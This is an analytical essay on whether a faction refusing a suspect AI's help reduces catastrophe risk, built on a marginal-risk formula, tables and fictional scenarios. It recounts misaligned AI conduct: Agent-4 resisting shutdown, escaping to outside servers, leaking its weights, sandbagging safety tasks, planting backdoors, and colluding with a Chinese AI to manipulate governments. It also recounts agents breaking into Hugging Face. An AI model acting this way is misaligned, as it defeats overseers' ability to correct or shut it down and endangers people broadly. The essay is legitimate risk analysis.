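# Whether refusing a suspect AI's help actually reduces AI risk

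## The choice, and how to measure what refusal achieves

A government, army, company or political movement in conflict with a human rival may one day be able to get help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that it does not trust. The system might decide the conflict by breaking into the enemy's networks, designing weapons, or running a propaganda campaign beyond the capacity of any human staff. But it may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people it should serve. It could then use whatever computers, access and authority it gained by helping to pursue its own aims afterwards. Accepting its help therefore risks an AI catastrophe, in which the AI takes power from humans or kills a large share of them.

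Refusing a suspect AI's help may be the safe course, but the AI still exists after one party turns it down. It might act without a human ally, or someone else might accept its offer. The safety gained by refusing is only how much lower the risk is than if the party had accepted. If that difference is small, the refuser may lose its war and gain very little safety.

Here, a faction is the party deciding whether to accept a suspect AI's help. A suspect AI is one that the faction has reason to think is misaligned, without being certain. A faction enlists the AI when it accepts the AI's help and gives it computers, access or authority. A faction that has enlisted the AI is a host.

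### What can follow a refusal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by a group that forecasts AI development, follows an offer of this kind. An American company finds evidence that its most capable system, Agent-4, is working against it. Government tests are ambiguous, and shutting the system down could mean losing the AI race to China, but the President orders the shutdown anyway because Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese developer also grows wary and freezes its copies, though it keeps the weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computers run the model). Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. It then leaks its weights onto public platforms and writes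 to the leaders of several dozen countries.

In a clever sales pitch, Agent-4 concedes that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It promises military and technological parity, full visibility into what it does, and the right to shut it down. It adds that countries that decline will "quickly be left behind" by those that accept. More than a dozen governments, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, start using it for low-stakes tasks.

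The author set out to explore what would happen if Agent-4 resisted being shut down, so its escape is a premise of the story, and the events that follow are not evidence of how likely they are. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, the company shuts Agent-4 down without resistance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, calls that a flaw and thinks a real system would probably find some way to resist. He also finds the newer story a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. The group has therefore written one story about Agent-4 in which refusal works and another in which it mostly doesn't. The outcomes differ because the stories make different assumptions about what the AI can do once its makers turn against it.

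AI agents have already escaped their operators' control. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI described the behaviour as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. This is far from bargaining with governments, but it makes an AI that operates where nobody authorised it seem less far-fetched.

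After a refusal, catastrophe could still come about in three ways. First, the AI could act without a host, running on stolen or rented computers and attacking or manipulating people directly. In the scenario, it plants hidden access points in the military software of countries that kept it away from their targeting systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the success of a misaligned system's bid for power depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the opposition it meets. More recently, Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covers a paper arguing that the next big risk is agents that never stop.

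The rival may instead enlist the AI, gaining the advantage the faction turned down and giving the AI a human ally anyway. In the scenario, China's leading model learns from the stolen copy of Agent-4, and the United States, which has just shut down its own copy, falls behind China for the first time.

Or a third party outside the conflict, such as another state, a company or a criminal organisation, could enlist the AI for its own reasons. Agent-4's leaked weights end up with hacker groups, crime syndicates and terrorist organisations, a few of which begin to synthesise viruses. A gang has far fewer resources than a great power, but it may also take far fewer precautions and may not care what the AI wants.

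### Absolute and marginal risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Every outcome at issue in the faction's decision is a catastrophe, so severity is more or less fixed and the faction can compare its options by the probability of catastrophe alone.

Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe, whoever contributes to it. Older industries often set safety limits on absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, even if other plants are riskier.

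Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and they note that it is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. For the faction, the marginal risk of accepting the AI's help is the probability of catastrophe if it accepts minus the probability if it refuses. This is also how much refusing reduces the risk.

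Absolute and marginal risk can differ greatly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gave an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, and nine times in ten the result is fatal, so the absolute risk is 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. A lone developer would add 72. The numbers are invented, and the post's author points out that real projects share similar technology, so their risks are correlated. That would make the third developer's contribution even smaller.

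Any measure of what refusal achieves depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several that AI companies could use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about which one they use. If the baseline includes the most dangerous models already on the market, almost any new model looks harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model anyone can download adds little risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that applying this reasoning to release after release could let the total risk grow exponentially.

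The right comparison for the faction is the counterfactual baseline, meaning what would happen if it refused, and with what probability. This differs from the baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which first estimates the risk without AI, relying heavily on historical frequencies and case studies, and then adds what AI contributes. The paper notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI have no such baseline. Without AI, there is no system to lose control of. The faction does have a baseline, because the AI exists whether or not the faction wants it, but there is no historical record from which to estimate it.

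### The formula

Four probabilities are enough for a first calculation. Let *a* be the chance of AI catastrophe if the faction accepts. Let *s* be the chance that someone else enlists the AI after a refusal, *b* the chance of catastrophe in that case, and *u* the chance of catastrophe if nobody enlists it. The risk after a refusal is then *s·b* + (1 − *s*)·*u*, and the reduction that refusal achieves is

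reduction = *a* − [*s·b* + (1 − *s*)·*u*]

The term *s·b* covers the rival and the third party together, and (1 − *s*)·*u* covers an AI that acts without a host. The figure for *a* has to include every way catastrophe could happen if the faction accepts, including anything the AI does through other hosts. Otherwise the subtraction compares part of the risk from accepting with all of the risk from refusing.

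All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose accepting the AI's help carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, a substitute host would be just as dangerous, and an AI without a host would have a 2% chance of causing catastrophe. If there is a 25% chance that someone else steps in, the risk after a refusal is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%, so refusing lowers the risk by 13.5 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other values, with *a* at 20% throughout.

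| Chance someone else enlists the AI (*s*) | Risk with that host (*b*) | Risk with no host (*u*) | Risk after refusal | Reduction from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 18 points |
| 25% | 20% | 2% | 6.5% | 13.5 points |
| 75% | 20% | 2% | 15.5% | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 20% | 2% | 19.1% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 20% | 15% | 16.25% | 3.75 points |
| 75% | 30% | 2% | 23% | −3 points |

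When the substitute host is as dangerous as the faction would have been (*b* = *a*), the formula simplifies to (1 − *s*) × (*a* − *u*). Refusal then reduces risk only to the extent that both nobody else enlists the AI and the AI is less dangerous without a host. In the row with *u* at 15%, for example, a substitute is unlikely, but refusal removes less than four percentage points of risk because the AI is nearly as dangerous without a host.

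The higher either quantity is, the less the other matters. With *s* at 25%, raising *u* by ten points lowers the reduction by 7.5 points. With *s* at 95%, the same change lowers it by half a point. Someone who is sure that a rival will enlist the AI therefore need not spend long on whether it could manage alone, and rivals matter little to someone who thinks it easily could.

In the last row of the table, a faction that would have watched the AI closely refuses, and the host that would replace it is sloppier, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Refusal raises the risk by 3 percentage points. The break-even value of *s* is (*a* − *u*) / (*b* − *u*), here 18/28, or about 64%. If *s* is higher, refusing makes things worse. This requires *b* to be greater than *a*, so anyone who says that refusal would be dangerous must also claim that the substitute would be a worse host, as well as a likely one.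 Factions in a war will easily believe that of their enemies, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

If a rival and a third party differ in how careful they are, *b* is the average of their risks, weighted by how likely each is to enlist the AI. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the rival enlists the AI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a separate 10% chance that a criminal group does so instead, with a 30% risk. Then *s* is 25% and *b* is 24%, and with *u* at 2% the reduction falls from 13.5 points to 12.5.

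The formula also treats a host that accepts as a replacement for one that refuses. But an AI that can copy itself may serve several factions at once, so a refusal can leave it with one fewer host even if others accept. The fictional Agent-4 has more than a dozen hosts and an ally in China's leading model, and even then the two AIs estimate their chance of takeover at only 10%.

### The cost of losing to the human enemy

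The formula covers only AI catastrophe. A faction that refuses decisive help may lose its war, and the people who live under it may suffer terribly as a result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) usefully separates three dangers of a Sino-American race: a rival may overtake you, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The paper is about developing AI, not wartime offers of help, but the same separation works here. The harm from defeat should be counted separately from AI risk. If fear of defeat affects the estimate of *u* or *s*, a desperate faction can understate the AI risk.

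A rough way to combine the columns is to ask how much worse than defeat an AI catastrophe would have to be to justify refusal. If refusing raises the chance of defeat without a catastrophe by 30 points and lowers the AI risk by 13.5 points, it is justified when catastrophe is more than about 2.2 times as bad as defeat. If it lowers the AI risk by only 4.5 points, catastrophe has to be nearly 7 times as bad, and at 0.9 points, over 33 times. Someone who thinks of catastrophe as human extinction may accept even the last ratio, but a faction whose enemy intends to exterminate it may not. Bystanders in other countries would share the catastrophe but not the defeat, so they have reason to weigh the two differently from either combatant.

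The two columns aren't independent. If the substitute host is the enemy, the same event cancels the safety gain and makes defeat more likely. Accepting the AI's help also has military dangers. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a sudden shift in the balance of power could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and an enemy that learned of the AI's help might well strike before it arrived.

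### Ways of refusing

So far *s*, *b* and *u* have been fixed numbers. In practice they depend on how the faction refuses, and the scenario includes three quite different ways to refuse.

The Chinese developer quietly freezes Agent-4 and keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. Refusing quietly avoids telling the enemy that the faction has given up an advantage. But it also gives other possible hosts no warning, so it does nothing to lower *s* or make them more careful. A later, more frightened leadership can also switch the stored copy back on.

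The United States refuses publicly and releases a redacted report on the tests. In principle this should help, because governments that read the evidence may refuse the AI too. In the story it partly backfires, because Agent-4 tells other leaders that Washington shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and many of them already suspect Washington of wanting such a tool. Publicity is likely to lower *s* among those who trust the refuser and may raise it among those who don't.

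Later the United States combines its refusal with an effort to keep other countries from hosting Agent-4, threatening trade restrictions and the expulsion of diplomats against any government that harbours it. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to governments that let inspectors search their large data centres, so that they can use a more trustworthy model, and its closest allies get limited votes on high-stakes decisions. All of those allies accept quickly. More than a dozen other countries do not, partly because borrowed computing power would leave them dependent on the United States. These reactions are invented and untested, but the mixed result is believable.

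In the formula, denial has the largest potential benefit. If it lowered *s* from 75% to 25% in the main example, the reduction would rise from 4.5 points to 13.5. Two-thirds of that benefit would come from the campaign against other hosts, and a faction that merely refused would be wrong to claim that share. Such a campaign does seem to require refusal, though, since a government running the AI itself can hardly demand that others stop.

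The way a faction refuses can also change *u*. Agent-4 leaks its weights because it has lost its American and Chinese computers and has little left to lose. Turning down an offer from an AI that already runs elsewhere need not provoke a similar response, but shutting down one that has spent months inside a faction's networks might. The timing of a refusal may therefore matter as much as the decision to refuse.

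People who agree on all the algebra can still disagree about whether a suspect AI could win without a human ally, how likely a rival or third party would be to enlist it, and whether one faction's refusal changes those chances by affecting what others do. A faction in danger may also be unable to estimate any of this fairly, because it badly wants the help and much of what it knows about its rivals' intentions may come from the AI making the offer. Some would object to relying on even a well-done calculation, because they think handing power to a system that may turn on everyone is wrong even if somebody else would have done it.

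## The case that refusal changes little

A faction may accept a suspect AI's help because it expects the danger to come anyway, whether the AI acts alone or helps another group. No government is known to have received such an offer, but politicians and AI companies already argue this way about whether to stop developing AI they don't fully trust while their rivals continue. However, a company that stops leaves its rivals to build a different system, which may turn out well or badly, while a faction that refuses a suspect AI may leave that same AI to its rival.

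### Who argues this way

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He published the essay on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian states would keep going. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology is worth so much and there is no way to enforce a ban.

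US Vice President JD Vance was less certain in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which RealClearReligion (2025) posted in May 2025. He thought a pause was conceivable if AI began to escape human control, but worried that the United States would pause alone while China carried on. President Donald Trump was blunter in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

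The plan Trump rejected was Amodei's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still believes that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, and that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake. Within eight months he had dropped his claim that slowing down is impossible, but he still held that one side achieves nothing by stopping alone, which is the only one of the two claims a faction needs when deciding whether to refuse an AI's help.

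### What has to be true

Refusing would end the danger if the AI could do nothing without the faction, so the argument holds only if the AI already has other ways to act, or soon will. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could manage without a body by taking over existing robots and vehicles, or by manipulating or paying people. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a faction may soon be refusing help from an AI that already controls many computers.

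For refusal to change little, rivals under the same pressure must also be likely to accept a suspect AI's help. In *AI 2027*, China's leading developer, the fictional DeepCent, knows that the Americans have had trouble with Agent-4 and suspects its own model of the same fault, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick fix, so China's leaders choose one that sounds good to everyone in the room and press on. They talk themselves into believing that their AI isn't misaligned. A frightened government could plausibly reason this way without being reckless or wicked.

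Refusing also means giving up influence over the AI. A host can decide which networks the AI may enter, read its messages and keep it away from weapons, while a refuser can only object to what other hosts allow. This matters more if the people who worry most are the ones who refuse. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 becomes an adviser to much of official Washington, and a few people won't use it. Others dismiss them as luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who do use it outperform them, which leaves decisions about the AI to the people who trust it.

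The last premise is that a careful host is better than a careless one. Amodei put this most clearly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed, and that when many groups can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether they lose control depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A faction at war could likewise argue that the world is safer if it takes the AI and watches it closely than if the enemy takes it and doesn't. So this premise, unlike the others, implies that refusal can be dangerous and not just useless.

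### The vote on Agent-4

The most detailed version of this dispute is in a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. By September 2027, the American company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 doing its AI research. Its researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, almost as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal workings suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each oddity could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if the replacement is less capable. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project.

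The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed.

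From here the story has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before, only more cautious. It designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. America's lead grows to three months. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and in 2030 the joint successor they designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

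In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in several dozen outside experts, and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict each other, which gives it enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December America's lead is gone. The President restores it by making the trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. China's AI turns out to be misaligned, but by then the Americans have a stronger one that is on their side, and humans stay in control.

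In both endings, China presses ahead with a misaligned AI whatever the Americans do, as the opponents of stopping argue. In the race ending, continuing protects the American lead, but nobody uses it to make the AI safe. In the slowdown ending, refusing uses up the whole lead, and the refusers survive because they have a huge reserve of computing power. A faction that was losing a war would probably have no such reserve, so the slowdown ending supports refusal less than it seems to, at least for the factions most likely to be tempted by the AI's help.

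*AI 2027* doesn't recommend its slowdown ending. The race ending was written first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending was then written as the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* rejects many of the choices made in both branches, although it considers slowing down better than racing.

### How much care has to achieve

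The careful-host argument depends on how much the host's precautions lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the faction and its substitute would give the AI the same resources, and let *k* be the fraction by which the faction's precautions cut the risk, so that *a* = (1 − *k*)·*b*. Putting this into the earlier formula, accepting is safer than refusing only if

*k* > (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*/*b*)

Suppose a suspect AI has a 30% chance of causing catastrophe if a careless rival enlists it and a 2% chance if nobody does. If a rival is 95% likely to enlist the AI after a faction refuses it, accepting is safer as long as the faction's precautions cut the 30% risk by more than about 5%. The required cut rises to 23% if the likelihood is 75%, and to 70% if it is 25%. The case for accepting is therefore strongest for someone who is almost certain that a careless rival will step in, because they need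 very little faith in precautions.

If the precautions don't work at all, *k* is zero and the argument fails, because the faction is then exactly as dangerous as the careless host it would replace, despite its good intentions. As long as the AI is less dangerous without a host, refusing then either lowers the risk or, if a substitute is certain, leaves it unchanged.

Even precautions that work may not make a careful faction the safer host, because careful factions can also be powerful. Suppose a careless militia with few computers would run a 12% risk by hosting the AI. A great power could give the AI far more resources and would run a 24% risk if it were equally careless, but its precautions cut that by a third, to 16%. By refusing, the great power would lower the risk by four percentage points, even if the militia were certain to host the AI instead.

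The chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027* is a careful-host policy. In the race ending, it makes matters worse because the extra training removes the warning signs without fixing the fault. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's precautions succeed because it is prepared to stop using Agent-4. Amodei's list of what careful builders do includes holding a model back when something looks wrong. A faction that accepts a suspect AI because it thinks refusing is pointless has already declined to do that. If the AI later looks worse, the faction will have the same reason to keep it and will depend on it more.

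Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that even well-resourced hosts notice trouble quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own internal testing. This is only one incident, and OpenAI was running a test, not guarding against an AI it already distrusted. But a faction at war would have less time to look for signs of trouble.

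Competition also makes companies less careful. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere developer in that position has reasons to overrate its own precautions, so its claims to be more careful than its rivals deserve some suspicion.

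### Whether accepting follows

Even if all of this is true and refusal would lower the risk only slightly, it doesn't follow that the faction should accept the AI's help.

The help has to bring a large benefit to justify accepting it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take eight billion lives, so if refusing lowers that risk by 0.9 percentage points, the smallest reduction in the earlier table, it saves 72 million lives on average. But the more freely the AI offers its help to everyone, the less advantage it gives to anyone. In the race ending, both governments get spectacular new weapons and neither wins. By accepting, the faction then avoids being the only side without the AI. That may be worth a great deal to people facing extermination, but it is less than the decisive victory the AI seemed to offer. The help may also be worth less than it looks, since the faction already suspects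 the AI of working for itself.

For refusal to change little, the faction must also be no more dangerous than its replacement. Suppose that if the faction refuses, someone else is 95% likely to enlist the AI. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the faction enlists it, 20% if someone else does, and 2% if nobody does. Refusing then lowers the risk by 10.9 percentage points, from 30% to 19.1%. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a weak excuse for a faction that would enlist the AI in a more dangerous way, for example by connecting it to the faction's nuclear forces.

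Finally, the argument holds only if there is no better third option. The opponents in *AI 2027* consider only sabotage and a treaty as ways to protect the lead, but the slowdown ending relies instead on pooling American computing power. OpenBrain's refusal is also only partial, because it still uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, believing it can keep Agent-4 under control. In the race ending, China does eventually offer unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

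Even when Amodei called stopping untenable, he proposed a third option, in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and then "spend" the resulting lead on building AI more carefully. Others who agree that stopping alone achieves little want everyone to slow down together. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives who feel unable to slow down safely by themselves and are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a more ambitious plan in July 2026, under which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

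Whether such a deal is available is disputed. The usual objection is that the United States couldn't check whether China was complying, so it has to race. Choussat and Khoja (2026) reject that objection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* and think the main obstacle is political. The politics are bad. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A faction at war would have to negotiate with even less trust, and perhaps within days.

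## The case that refusal lowers the risk

"If we don't take it, they will" is a weaker reason to accept a suspect AI's help than to hire a mercenary army, which can fight on only one side at a time. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call an AI model "non-rivalrous" because anyone who has it can copy it for free and one user doesn't get in another's way. They conclude that the United States and China could share a jointly built model. But this also means that a faction's rival may enlist the AI whatever the faction does, in which case accepting gives the AI two hosts instead of one.

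### Substitution and addition

Substitution means that a rival faction enlists the AI because the first one refused, so the number of hosts doesn't fall. Addition means that the AI can serve several factions at once, so each acceptance adds a host and each refusal means one fewer. The two are easy to confuse because the rival ends up hosting the AI either way. The difference is that if the first faction had accepted, the rival would have gone without the AI under substitution but enlisted it anyway under addition.

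The difference can be large. In the earlier example, with a 20% risk from either host, a 2% risk with none and a 75% chance that the rival would step in, refusing lowered the risk by 4.5 percentage points, to 15.5%. If the rival is instead 75% likely to enlist the AI whether or not the faction does, and the risks from the two hosts are independent, the risk after a refusal is still 15.5%. But the risk after accepting is now 32%, because there is a 75% chance that the AI has two hosts, which together pose a 36% risk. Refusing then lowers the risk by 16.5 points, more than three times as much as before.

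Someone who wants to accept the AI's help therefore has to show that the rival would refuse it if the faction accepted, which is a strange thing to expect of an enemy in wartime. Showing that the rival will accept too isn't enough.

Substitution can still happen. For example, a single copy on a captured machine can belong to only one side. Goldstein and Salib also point out that copying a model is free but running it isn't, so a country with 10,000 times less computing power can run 10,000 times fewer copies. An AI with only a few rented computers might have to choose whom to help. It might also promise to work for only one faction, which would make its help more valuable, but the faction would have no good way to check. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagined an AI sending its source code to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world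 domination", which it could do for at most one of them.

### One host among many

Suppose, for illustration, that each host independently gives the AI a 4% chance of obtaining what it needs to cause a catastrophe. With twelve hosts, the chance that the AI obtains it from at least one is 1 − 0.96¹², or 38.73%. With eleven, it is 36.18%. One refusal therefore lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points, even if the other eleven hosts accept.

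More generally, if each host brings a risk *p* and *m* other factions accept, one refusal lowers the total risk by *p* × (1 − *p*)^*m*, the chance that the AI would have got what it needed from the host that refused and from none of the others. The table shows this reduction in percentage points, assuming that an AI with no host is harmless.

| Risk from each host | No other hosts | 1 other host | 11 other hosts |
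|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 95 | 4.8 | almost 0 |

The more dangerous each host is, the more other hosts reduce the risk that one more adds. If a single host is nearly enough to doom everyone, a second adds very little, but if hosting is only moderately dangerous, even a twelfth adds a good deal.

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of refusing, because the hosts' risks wouldn't be independent. Every host would run copies of the same system, so if it is misaligned in one country, it is probably misaligned in all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is harmless, and that each host creates an 8% risk if it isn't. A lone host still creates a 4% risk, but refusing to become the twelfth host now lowers the total risk by only 1.6 percentage points.

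The AI might instead need a minimum number of hosts, perhaps to gather enough computers. One refusal then matters only if it leaves the AI short of that number, much as one vote matters only if it decides an election. If the AI needs ten hosts, one refusal prevents the catastrophe when exactly ten factions would otherwise have accepted, but changes nothing when twelve would have.

But a faction seldom knows how many others will accept, so it has to estimate the chance that its own choice will be decisive. Suppose the AI needs six hosts, has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe once it has them, and is asking eleven other factions that are each 50% likely to accept. There is about a 23% chance that exactly five of them will accept, so refusing removes about 9 percentage points of risk, far more than in the first example. If each of the eleven is 90% likely to accept, the chance that exactly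 five will is only about 0.03%, and refusing removes almost no risk.

A great power could also be worth as much to an AI as several small hosts. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and China's leading model, Deep-2, agree to split their winnings, with two-thirds going to Deep-2 because it has more computing power and the trust of a government much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts. If real AIs would value their hosts in the same way, a powerful faction's refusal is more likely to be decisive than a small militia's.

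### What a refuser withholds

A host gives a suspect AI computers, access to weapons and networks, and the legal protection of an organisation that can keep inspectors out. Those who refuse the AI's help withhold all of these. In the scenario, Agent-4 regards escaping on its own as a last resort because it would have little computing power and no powerful allies.

Refusing the AI's help also keeps a country from becoming its defender against other humans. Once a government's air defences run on the AI, attacking the AI means attacking the country, and its soldiers will protect the system even from people who are right to fear it. In the Agent-4 scenario, some of the AI's hosts threaten to bomb American data centres unless the United States halts its AI development, and an Iranian drone swarm hits one in the United Arab Emirates. When the Americans retaliate with cyberattacks, Agent-4 helps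 its hosts recover. The scenario is fictional, but states have fought over oilfields and shipping lanes because they relied on them, and it would be surprising if they didn't also fight over an AI they relied on.

Finally, a refuser stays free to act against the AI. It can search its own networks, publish what it finds, cut off supplies to hosts or attack the computers the AI runs on. A host can do much less without crippling its own defences. In the scenario, the United States has shut down Agent-4 and is the main obstacle to a takeover. The two misaligned AIs expect the Americans to use their huge stock of computers to improve a more trustworthy model, Elara-3, until it far surpasses both AIs. The AIs would probably lose an open fight, so they settle for a deal.

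The deal is a bad one, since it gives the misaligned AIs three-quarters of outer space and requires the world to shut down about 90% of its AI computing power for several months. According to a note to the scenario, the agreement could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war. Even so, the humans can bargain only because a great power isn't depending on Agent-4.

In the formula, this freedom lowers *b*, the risk when somebody else hosts the AI. Suppose the refuser's opposition cut the risk from the rival's hosting from 20% to 15%. In the two-host example, the risk after a refusal would then fall from 15.5% to 11.75%, and refusing would lower the risk by about 20 points compared with accepting.

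### If no host survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI, take the most extreme view of the danger of hosting. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI do what its makers want, so whoever builds one will die along with everyone else. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, answers people who hope that the good side will get there first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leadership, puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments take aggressive action soon.

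Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about building superintelligence, and an AI that offers to win a war may be much weaker. Their argument applies to a faction whose help would let the AI become superintelligent or design a superintelligence. In that case, they argue, hosting the AI is equally fatal however careful the host is. On this view, "better us than them" is mistaken because it assumes that one host is safer than another.

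In the formula, *a* and *b* are then both close to 100%. If an AI with no host is harmless, refusing reduces the risk by about 1 − *s*, the chance that nobody else accepts. Refusing removes nearly all the risk if everyone else also refuses, but almost none if anyone else accepts. As the bottom row of the table shows, an additional host adds little risk, because one is already enough.

A faction can have reason to refuse an AI's help even when others would probably host it, because if everyone dies, the winner dies too. Suppose the risk that everyone dies is 95% if the AI has a host and 5% if it doesn't, and that another faction is 95% likely to host it if this one refuses. Refusing then almost doubles the chance that the faction's people survive, from 5% to 9.5%, though the faction may well lose the war.

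Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than a single refusal. *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on the book's website, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, examines several possible futures, including one in which countries hold each other back by sabotage. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one in which the world builds the means to halt dangerous AI work and then uses them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a stable moratorium would have to be lasting, global and enforceable, with close monitoring of advanced chips and limits on publishing certain algorithmic improvements. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would still let people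 use today's safe applications.

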